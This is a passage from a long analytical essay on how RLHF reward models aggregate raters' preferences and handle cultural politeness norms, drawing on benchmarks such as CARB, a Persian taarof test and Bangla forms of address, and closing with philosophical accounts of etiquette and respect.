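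The modest majority becomes near-uniform behaviour because training rewards the language model for high scores, not for matching the raters' proportions. A direct answer scores 0.49 points higher than a softened one, so every switch to directness raises the average. Moving from an even split to 99.3 per cent direct answers raises the average score by about 0.24 points and the penalty by about 0.06, so a much heavier penalty would be needed to keep the mixture.

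| Penalty weight | Share of direct answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version of this result. They report that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which amounts to raising the raters' preference to between the 10th and 100th power. In their example, a weight of 0.1 turns an 80 to 20 split into 99.9999 per cent in favour of the majority's choice. OpenAI's weight for InstructGPT was about 0.02.

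The formula gives the result that perfect training would reach. Real training stops earlier, and real answers differ in many ways besides directness, so a developer should not expect exactly 99.3 per cent.

The result also depends on how the language model behaved before training. If it gave the direct answer 1 per cent of the time, the same scores would raise that share to 57 per cent, but if it started at 0.1 per cent, they would raise it to 12 per cent. A style that is rare in the text a model first learned from can therefore stay rare even if most raters like it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model is so lopsided that training discards the minority's preference completely.

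### Is near-uniform behaviour a mistake?

If users have the same preferences as the raters, always giving the direct answer suits them 62 per cent of the time. A language model that gave it at random 62 per cent of the time, to match the raters' proportions, would suit them only 53 per cent of the time, because it would more often give users the style they don't prefer. A developer who knows nothing about individual users and wants to please as many as possible is therefore better off with a model that almost always gives the direct answer.

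It can also be a sensible way to handle careless ratings. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If the 38 per cent who chose the softened answer had just clicked too fast, nobody would want the language model to imitate them.

The direct answer suits the larger group 80 per cent of the time but the smaller group only 20 per cent of the time. If the language model could tell the groups apart and answer each in its preferred style, it would suit both 80 per cent of the time, which it cannot achieve by varying its style at random.

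A developer would first have to know that there are two groups. A pooled rate of 62 per cent could also come from raters who all slightly prefer directness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats rating as a kind of voting, explains that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

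Suppose each rater in the example judges two similar pairs of answers. If all the raters have the same slight preference, 53 per cent of them will choose the same style both times, compared with 68 per cent if they come from the two groups. The developer can see this difference only if the dataset records which rater made each choice.

### What the prompt can reveal

The reward model's input includes the prompt but not the rater's identity. If the two communities write recognizably different prompts, and each community's raters judge answers to their own community's prompts, the reward model can learn a separate score gap for each community. With the figures above, the language model would give nearly everyone in the larger group a direct answer and nearly everyone in the smaller group a softened one.

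A partial clue to a user's group can have almost as large an effect. Suppose only 40 per cent of the people who write and rate prompts in one language belong to the group that favours directness. The pooled rate for those prompts is 0.44 and the score gap is −0.24, so the share of direct answers falls from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. The 40 per cent who like directness now mostly get the wrong style because of the language they write in.

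A prompt's language helps a reward model learn different norms only if the ratings also differ by language. If a company translates its English prompts into Korean and reuses the English raters' choices, the Korean data contain no information about Korean preferences.

Studies of finished language models suggest that the language of a prompt is an unreliable clue to cultural norms. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in the local language for seven countries and found almost the same average rate of culturally sensitive answers, 47.5 per cent in both cases. The rate was slightly higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly higher in English for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), switching to the user's native language moved Claude's answers towards collectivist values and Gemini's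 in the opposite direction. A language model may also infer cultural context without using it in its answer, as the title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) states. These results concern values and sensitivities, and they don't isolate the reward model's effect on them.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

With only two answers, pooling ratings amounts to a majority vote. With three or more, pooling ranks the answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the other candidates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for reward models fitted in the usual way to data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's community.

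Halpern and colleagues restate the proof. At the best fit, each answer's average win rate according to the formula must equal its average win rate in the data, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer's win rate according to the formula always rises with its score, so the answer with the higher average win rate in the data must have the higher score.

The example can include a third correction, the hint "You might want to check that date." In a hypothetical group of raters, 55 per cent rank the direct answer first, the softened one second and the hint third. The other 45 per cent rank the softened answer first, the hint second and the direct answer third.

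| Answer | Preferred to direct | Preferred to softened | Preferred to hint | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Softened | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Hint | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The softened answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the direct answer to either alternative. It scores about 0.53 points higher than the direct answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a language model that starts out equally likely to give each answer would end up giving the softened answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

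This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the softened answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. If communities disagree about tact, a pooled reward model may therefore learn to favour a cautious middle style that few people would choose first.

The result also depends on which answers the developer included. Without the hint, the direct answer wins by 55 to 45, even though no rater liked the hint best and no rater's opinion of the direct and softened answers has changed. Including near-copies of an answer can shift the scores in the same way, and language models often produce near-copies when asked for several replies.

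Raters could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 per cent pretended to prefer the hint to the softened answer, the softened answer's Borda count would fall to 45 per cent and the direct answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. Ordinary contractors rarely know enough about other raters' choices to do this, but an organised group might.

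A more common problem is that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention it less, which saves them a little time but does great harm to poorer students. The paper proves that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit to users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that a single language model does best by following the average reward across types of user, but that finding this average requires information about the raters.

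The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models generalise from limited data, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can misrank two answers even when every rater agrees which is better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real ratings. In one half of a public dataset, raters had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the dangerous reply higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25 per cent for one trained on both halves. These raters differed in their instructions, not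 their culture, but the reward model had no information about which standard lay behind a choice, just as it would have none about a rater's community.

### When every candidate sounds the same

Raters can only choose a style that appears among the candidate answers. If all the candidates are softened, a rater who wants "That date is wrong" has to pick the least bad option, perhaps the shortest. The ratings then contain no evidence that anyone wanted a direct answer, no matter how many raters did.

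*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that this happens with values. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with samples of 3,000 chosen to represent each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four short replies. For most prompts, two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

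People varied widely within each country but little between countries. In the study of offensive comments, too, individuals differed far more than countries did. The researchers suspect that the countries looked similar partly because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the two scales come from surveys about subjects such as religion and abortion.

They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. Drawing four answers from one model produced at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and choosing words more randomly did not reliably help.

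As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

To test how the variety of candidate replies affects training, researchers took the prompts from PRISM and had a language model play a rater who always favoured one kind of value. When the candidates were PRISM's original replies, fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions on that value only about half the time, as expected by chance. With deliberately varied candidates, they won 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The simulated rater was the same in both cases, so the candidates must have caused the improvement.

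The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset in which people choose among four replies.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey, though the full group does not represent those countries' populations. Because each rater made many choices and the dataset keeps each rater's choices separate, researchers can check whether disagreement comes from stable groups or from noise. Raters also explained 44 per cent of their choices in their own words, so researchers could search these explanations for complaints that a reply was too blunt or too long.

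However, the candidate answers vary in values and were not designed to vary in tact, so four answers can express four views of family life equally gently. To learn how people want to be corrected, a developer would have to offer them the same correction in direct and softened forms.

### What existing reward models have learned about culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduced a test called CARB. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four areas: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each of 8,576 prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

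Qwen3-235B, a general language model asked to act as a judge, had the highest average, at 76.5 per cent. The best reward model that returns only a score reached 73.0 per cent. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

The researchers also tested what affects the scores. They took 100 answers each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets on everyday knowledge and altered them in four ways. One alteration changed the cultural content and should have changed the score. The other three removed the name of the culture, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it, and should have made little difference. Three of the ten reward models tested produced scores that followed this pattern. The scores from the seven weaker models changed more in response to the surface alterations than to the change in content, so a language model trained on them might learn to name the user's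 culture often without getting its customs right.

CARB helps predict how language models handle cultural questions. When the researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the results on cultural tests, while scores on a translated general test explained less than 10 per cent.

It provides little evidence about tact, because language models wrote the wrong answers from reference material about the wrong cultural facts. For example, an answer about funerals in Thailand might be based on customs from somewhere else. A reward model can reject such an answer because it is false, without having learned how a Thai user would like to be told something.

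The rephrasing test would even be misleading as a test of tact, because a reward model does well on it by mostly ignoring wording. That is reasonable for checking facts. But "That date is wrong" and "I may be mistaken, but I think it was 1967" differ mainly in wording, and a reward model that ignored the difference couldn't judge which was more polite.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to manners. Each prompt describes a social situation in one of 19 cultures and asks what the person in it should do, without stating the local norm. Seven general reward models each selected their top-scoring answer from eight. On the paper's own test, random choice scored 3.60 out of 5 and the general reward models scored 3.61 to 3.82. On another team's test, all seven did slightly worse than random choice. CRISP's specialised reward model did better on both tests, scoring 3.89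 on the first. But a language model supplied both its training labels and the marks on that first test, so it may partly have learned how that language model scores answers. The prompts also concern how people should behave towards each other, and people may want a machine to address them differently.

### Why English ratings can seem to be enough

*CRISP* and CARB suggest that general reward models are weak on culture. Yet *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained only on English data did better in other languages than models trained in those languages.

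Hong and colleagues machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, using two small multilingual language models, and tested them on a translated version of RewardBench, a standard English test. The English-trained reward models had the higher average score in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. The researchers think that training in English does less damage to what the underlying language model has already learned about other languages.

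Most of the largest gains were in reasoning, which includes programming and mathematics. In Chinese, the English-trained reward models scored 27 points higher on reasoning with one underlying model and 17 with the other. Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on whether the request is in English or Chinese, so a reward model that learns to recognise correct programs from English data can also recognise them in Chinese.

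The Korean reward model learned from English preferences machine-translated into Korean, and the test measured which reward model better reproduced English preferences in Korean. The study therefore shows that what a reward model learns about English-language raters' preferences carries over well between languages. It could not show whether Korean speakers prefer the same answers, because it did not include Korean speakers' choices between Korean answers.

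Translated tests may also leave out the cases where culture matters most. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and removed prompts with serious translation errors or concepts specific to English. Removing these prompts makes the test a fairer measure of language skill but less likely to reveal differences in norms. Even so, some reward models scored more than 13 per cent lower outside English. When a model chose different answers in different languages, it was usually in ordinary chat, where there is often no single correct answer.

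A reward model can do well on a translated test and less well on CARB. Qwen3-235B scored 92.3 per cent on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, which is translated, and 76.0 per cent on the same languages in CARB. Part of this gap comes from the format, because M-RewardBench offers two answers and CARB four. If we rescale both scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, they are about 85 and 68.

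A reward model can pick the better answer in every language and still score the same answer differently from one language to another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and AI judges on the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text online, such as Hindi and Hebrew, and lower in English, French and Italian. In one case, a reward model correctly ranked two answers to a loaded question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the worse answer −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian, so a filter with one cut-off for all languages blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

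This shift, like a human rater's generosity with a scale, has no effect when a developer compares answers in the same language. It can do harm when the developer applies one cut-off score everywhere, or compares average scores between countries and concludes that its Hindi users are getting better answers than its French ones.

On Hong and colleagues' Chinese chat test, the English-trained reward models scored 14 and 11 points lower than the Chinese-trained ones, which is a small reason to doubt that English ratings are enough to teach tact. But chat scores rose in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and the Chinese test was also a translation, so the gap may have nothing to do with norms. A better experiment would train one reward model on English speakers' choices between blunt and softened corrections and another on Chinese speakers' choices, then test which better predicts other Chinese speakers'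 choices.

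## Do language models and automatic politeness measures handle norms unlike those of English?

A test translated from English cannot show whether a model knows a custom that English speakers don't have, such as Persian *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might say thank you and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying. In taarof, hosts also keep offering food to guests who have declined it, and people refuse gifts before accepting them.

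### The taarof benchmark

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 450 short role-plays, most of them set in Iran. Each gives the model a part and ends with a remark for it to answer. In about 70 per cent of them, custom calls for taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. In one, a chief executive should accept a traditional drink that an employee has brought for everyone, because declining could seem disrespectful.

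The researchers took the expected answers from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer met the expectation. Its judgements matched human ones on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 answers. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the role-plays: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians.

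| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. Some non-Iranian participants mistook ritual insistence for aggression. In one role-play, the host tells a guest who has refused chocolate several times, "I won't take no for an answer." One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

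The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. They all date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The role-plays are public, so anyone could run them again.

Even these models could handle taarof better than their English scores suggested. When the researchers translated the role-plays into Persian, DeepSeek's score where taarof was expected rose from 37 to 69 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The two small Llama models gained 11 to 13 points. When the researchers kept the English text but removed the mention of Iran, the three larger models' scores stayed about the same, so they had apparently made little use of the setting. Language had a much bigger effect here than in *XL-SafetyBench*, where prompts in the local language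 made almost no difference on average. This may be because people mostly perform taarof in Persian, so the language itself is a strong clue.

Llama also improved quickly with teaching. On 105 role-plays kept for testing, its score where taarof was expected rose from 37 to 58 per cent when the prompt included 12 worked examples. It rose to 79 per cent, close to the native speakers' 82 per cent, after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Llama also went from 17 to 19 correct answers on the 27 role-plays where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

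This is encouraging for a developer who can collect a few hundred good examples. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training answers and also judged the results, and the training and test examples drew on the same list of customs. Llama may have learned the benchmark's rules without becoming much better at taarof in general.

### Polite answers that break the custom

The most important result for rating comes from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, who tested a standard measure of politeness on Llama's answers. The measure, Intel's open-source classifier Polite Guard, sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of the answers polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. The gap is about 43 per cent of all the answers, so at least half of those rated polite or somewhat polite broke Persian custom.

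In one case a co-worker offers to share lunch, and Llama replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The wording is polite, but accepting the first offer is a mistake, and a classifier that looks for courteous phrases won't detect it. Raters who don't know the custom might miss it too, since someone who would accept the lunch at once would probably see no fault in a model that did the same. The study did not test this with its non-Iranian participants, who wrote answers but did not rate any.

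The expected answers are also open to question, since native speakers departed from them almost one time in five. In one role-play, a boss suggests a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. After training, Llama said it would choose a restaurant with other food. The benchmark counts this as a failure because an employee should at first keep such needs to themselves. Some Iranians might well mention the allergy. In another role-play, Llama tells a friend that her sandwich is "a bit too plain", and the researchers list this as stating the truth too directly. A rater who puts truthfulness first, as OpenAI's instructions for final evaluations required, could prefer the honest answer.

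The custom in these scenes applies to men and women alike, but in 110 matched pairs of role-plays that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met expectations 44 per cent of the time when the other person was a woman and 31 per cent when it was a man. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. Some correct answers were also given for bad reasons. Claude gave up a seat on a crowded bus, as taarof requires, but explained that "Ladies should be offered a seat".

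*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a benchmark on one politeness ritual is too narrow to assess how well a model fits a culture. The objection is fair, though a broader test could easily have missed the gap between polite wording and appropriate behaviour. A more serious limit is that the model always plays a person in the scene. The results matter for an assistant that drafts messages to Iranian colleagues or advises a tourist on what to tell the driver, but they don't show that Iranians want a chatbot to perform taarof with them.

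### Forms of address in Bangla, Korean and Japanese

Newer results from Bangladesh weaken Gohari Sadr and colleagues' view that the models' failures reflect a bias towards Western directness. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* is respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. In *BanglaSocialBench*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models scenes written by native speakers and asked which form of address suited each one. The models scored between 46 and 81 per cent.

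When models chose the wrong pronoun, they were usually too formal. They often picked *apni* where Bangladeshis preferred *tumi* or *tui*, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one, and they rarely made the opposite mistake. A careful stranger might thank a driver warmly for a free ride or call a child *apni*, so perhaps the models had learned one cautious kind of courtesy and used it where it didn't fit. Neither study tested this, and Sijan and colleagues suggest more simply that the Bangla errors occur because most of the Bangla text available for training is formal.

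In 157 of the scenes, Bangladeshis accepted two pronouns. In a typical one of these scenes, five of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could read gave almost all the probability to one pronoun. Either pronoun is fine in a single reply, but across many users such a model would show little of the variation found among Bangladeshis.

Korean marks levels of politeness in verb endings, and AI judges have trouble telling some of them apart. *LoCar* (2026), a test of assistants in cars, compared AI judges with human ones. Their agreement on speech levels was only 0.69, partly because the AI judges confused the polite *haeyo* style with the more formal *hapsyo* style. Adding a simple program that checks sentence endings raised agreement to 0.94.

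Where grammar encodes politeness, a simple rule can correct an AI judge. However, the program only checks whether the assistant used the level the developer chose, so someone still has to decide which level suits a particular driver. An assistant that remembers its user might work out the right level, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports little evidence yet that memory helps models adapt to a user's norms.

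Other parts of politeness are harder to test. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 test items for each of four features of Japanese and tried them on a very small Japanese model. For honorifics, the model's preferred wording changed to suit the relationship in 93 per cent of items. Braun also tested polite, indirect refusals such as *chotto…* (literally "a little…"). From the model's internal state, a simple classifier could correctly identify whether a scene called for an indirect refusal 95 per cent of the time, which suggested that the model distinguished the two kinds of scene. But the items had mixed up politeness with length, and once Braun adjusted for the length of the replies, the model's preference changed with the scene in only 43 per cent of items.

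### Measuring politeness in several languages

For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected 500 requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Tamil and Russian, from pages where Wikipedia editors talk to one another. Three bilingual people rated the politeness of each request. Srinivasan and Choi then tested whether a multilingual model that had learned politeness only from English ratings could tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. It was right 89 per cent of the time in English and 81 per cent on average in the other languages, ranging from 67 per cent in Russian to 87 per cent in Hindi. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people scored around 90.

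This result is weaker evidence that politeness is much the same everywhere than it looks, because the way the researchers chose raters favoured it. They compared applicants' scores with the confident predictions of the same English-trained model and turned away people whose scores differed widely. Someone with quite different norms might have failed this test. The researchers also left out the middle half of the requests, where people are most likely to disagree.

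The raters also scored some English requests. In eight of the nine languages, they agreed with one another more about requests in their own language than about English ones. The average correlation between raters was 0.46 in their own language and 0.36 in English. A company that hires people abroad to rate the politeness of English answers may therefore get less consistent ratings than it would for answers in their first language.

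In *Comparing Styles across Languages* (2023), Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues had native speakers rate 22,800 short passages in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, also from Wikipedia. They kept the neutral passages and did not adjust for how generously people used the scale. Their classifier linked words like "bro" and "mate" to rudeness in English but to politeness in Japanese, and yes-or-no questions to rudeness in Chinese but not in English. It learned these patterns from one kind of conversation, arguments between Wikipedia editors, and they may not match what speakers would say about their own manners.

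The raters came from the same language community but often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, was only 0.186. The classifier therefore learned an average opinion that the raters often didn't share.

Newer datasets cover forms of politeness that lists of English phrases would miss. *The Mask of Civility* (2026) tests whether models can recognise mock politeness in Chinese, the use of polite words to be rude. *ADAB* (2026) bases its Arabic labels on both Leech's principles and ideas from classical Arabic rhetoric, such as gentle speech and the good word.

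### Politeness lost in translation

Suppose an American student writes a polite message that mentions a professor by first name, and an AI system translates it into Japanese word for word. A Japanese reader may find it slightly rude. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how well translation preserves politeness. They used native speakers' ratings to train a separate politeness scorer for each of four languages, then compared each original's score with its translation's. If translation preserved politeness perfectly, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1.

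For GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.61 for translations into English but only 0.39 for translations into Japanese. Very polite and very rude messages both came out closer to neutral in translation. Translations that scored well on two widely used automatic measures of translation quality were no better at keeping the original's style. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating into Japanese often choose the wrong level of formality because English gives few clues about it.

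The scorers can show a broad tendency, but they were too imprecise for a developer to rely on them to judge whether a particular translation is rude. On a scale from 0 to 1, their typical error in Japanese was 0.16, while the politeness of ordinary Japanese passages varied by about 0.20.

The researchers also tried to improve the translations by first giving GPT-4 five passages by native speakers that were about as polite as the original. The correlation for Japanese rose to 0.70. Three bilingual judges for each language compared these translations with ones made under a plain instruction to preserve politeness, and the majority favoured the new method in about 61 per cent of cases. This preference is modest, and the judges barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.167 between two judges.

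A standard formula shows how many judges a developer would need at this level of agreement. If two judges correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k judges will correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.167, two panels of three raters would correlate at only 0.38, and reaching 0.80 would take panels of about 20. The task was unusually hard because both translations were attempts to keep the original's politeness. But a rater comparing two courteous chatbot answers faces a similar choice, and companies often ask only one person to make it.

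### Being rude to a chatbot

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied the politeness of the user, not the politeness of the answers. They wrote the PLUM corpus, a set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts range from "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works?" to "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." Five models answered the prompts, sometimes after a polite or rude conversation, and automatic tools scored the answers for qualities such as clarity and readability.

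The paper's statistical tests support much less than it concludes. It recommends courteous or direct prompts in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish, and explains the differences by each culture's habits of conversation. But the politeness of the prompt reliably affected scores in Spanish and not in English or Hindi. In Spanish, answers to rude prompts scored up to 0.07 higher than answers to friendly ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, answers scored 0.03 higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one.

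Even the Spanish result is weak evidence about Spanish speakers, because none of them judged the answers. Some of the tools were also made for English. The readability formula, for instance, is calibrated to the length of English words and sentences. And the best-scoring Spanish prompts were insulting as well as direct, in the style of "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" A community can value plain speech without liking insults. Mehta and colleagues' prompts are useful, but a developer can't learn from the scores what kind of answer Hindi or Spanish speakers would find polite.

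### Models that hedge their praise

Models can also differ from English speakers in how they express politeness in English. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) used Yoon and colleagues' scenarios, in which someone asks for an opinion on a poem or a talk. They had people and three language models write feedback in their own words, then sorted the replies using Brown and Levinson's categories.

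Both people and models gave more compliments when the work was good. People also hedged less, presumably because they had nothing unpleasant to soften. The models kept using negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrases, even when the speaker was supposed to love the work. A listener who reads hedging as doubt could think a fine performance was only adequate, although Zhao and Hawkins did not test how listeners understood the replies.

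People who compared the replies preferred the model's to the human one in 66 per cent of trials. The chosen and rejected replies used much the same mix of strategies, so hedging does not seem to have affected their choices much. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that many of them ignored what the speaker was supposed to think and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. If so, collecting more preference pairs of this kind would do little to teach a model when to stop hedging. Developers might learn more by asking raters to guess the speaker's real opinion and checking whether they are right.

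## Does variation in norms show that no universal standard is justified?

An Iranian taxi driver may offer a free ride that the passenger must refuse, and a Trobriand Islander may disown an insult by calling it *sopa*. Because customs vary this much, it is tempting to conclude that no developer should judge answers for everyone by one standard. The argument runs as follows:

1. Communities differ in their norms about how much to say, how plainly and how politely.
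2. Where communities differ about a norm, no single standard is right for all of them.
3. So no universal rating standard is right.

Fieldwork supports the first premise, at least for norms of conduct, but it can't support the second, which is about what justifies a norm. Some societies have accepted slavery, and few people today conclude that it was right in those societies. Agreement across societies doesn't show that a norm is justified either. Interrupting women more than men would not become fair if people in every country did it.

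People who accept the second premise often want developers to judge each answer by the norms of the user's community. But that is itself a standard for all developers and users. It may be a good one, but it needs a reason, such as that people deserve courtesy they can recognise. That reason would support a universal standard that takes account of local customs.

### Why follow a rule of manners?

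Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) compares different uses of the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he is going somewhere else, we take the advice back. Rules of etiquette don't depend on what a person wants in this way. In the etiquette Foot describes, someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not withdraw the remark on hearing that the member will resign tomorrow.

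Yet Foot denied that etiquette has any "automatic reason-giving force". People can accept that they are breaking a rule of etiquette and still ask why they should care. Foot also argued, controversially, that the same is true of morality. She later abandoned that view, but her point about etiquette doesn't depend on it. A Korean rater may be correct that an email to a director breaks Korean etiquette, but the developer still needs a reason to train a model to follow that etiquette. Often the reason is obvious, for example that the email would offend the director and embarrass the user.

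Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, offers a more general reason. She argues that we owe people respect, which takes more than leaving them free to pursue their goals. She imagines a community where everyone takes account of everyone else's goals, but someone still examines their fingernails whenever you try to talk to them, implying that your feelings don't matter. In her view, good manners are how we directly acknowledge that other people matter.

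The gestures that show regard for others depend on convention. Buss takes an example from David Hume, in which a Spanish host goes out of his house before his guest to show that he leaves the guest master of everything in it. In other countries, the host shows regard by leaving last. A Spanish guest in one of those countries might feel slighted, although hosts in both places mean to honour their guests.

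Buss says she can't prove her view. A critic could agree that the person with the fingernails is unkind and still deny that courtesy is a separate part of respect. But a developer only needs to accept that rudeness hurts people and that what counts as rude depends partly on local convention.

In 2000, the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun distinguished respecting people from showing them respect. In one of her examples, a man carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while saying, "Don't worry, I won't step on your precious grass." He respects the neighbour's wishes but is not civil. For Calhoun, civility means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness in a "common language" of signs that the other person will understand. Society's norms determine what those signs are, so being civil can conflict with treating someone with genuine respect.

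Love (2017), in *Civility*, thinks Calhoun's account gives society too much authority. He imagines Mina, who lives under a dictator and may have lost her family in one of his purges. Guests in her country must bless the dictator when they enter a house, but Mina bows and thanks her hosts instead. On Calhoun's account, she has failed to display respect, whatever she meant. Love would let her explain herself and find another gesture that she and her hosts can accept. He adds that a society with many traditions may have no common language of respect. An assistant with users in many countries has this problem all the time.

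The early Confucians also gave manners a central place in ethics. Their word *li*, often translated as "ritual", covers everything from funerals to greeting a visitor. Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, explains that *li* includes both etiquette (local rules) and manners (the values behind those rules, often shared across cultures).

*Ritual and Rightness in the Analects* (Sarkissian, 2014) discusses a passage in which Confucius considers two changes that people had already made to a ceremony. He accepts silk caps in place of hemp ones, apparently because they are more practical and don't alter the ceremony's meaning. But he rejects bowing at the top of the temple stairs instead of at the bottom. The bow at the bottom is a request for permission to go up, and he thought it arrogant to presume that permission by bowing at the top. So Confucius did not treat a custom as right just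 because people had adopted it. He was not a relativist about cultures either, and on one reading that Sarkissian reports, he never considered that another tradition might be a genuine alternative to his own.

The Confucians also thought that people learn respect by practising it. In *The Moral Gravity of Mere Trifles*, Olberding applies this to the US Supreme Court, where a study found that female justices were each interrupted about three times as often, on average, as their male colleagues. Few interrupters probably mean to treat women worse, so good intentions may not stop them. Olberding recommends a rule against interrupting anyone, which people follow until it becomes a habit. This is an argument for some fixed rules that apply to everyone. Raters and language models can also treat people unequally without anyone intending it, and a rule that covers all users makes such differences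 easier to notice.

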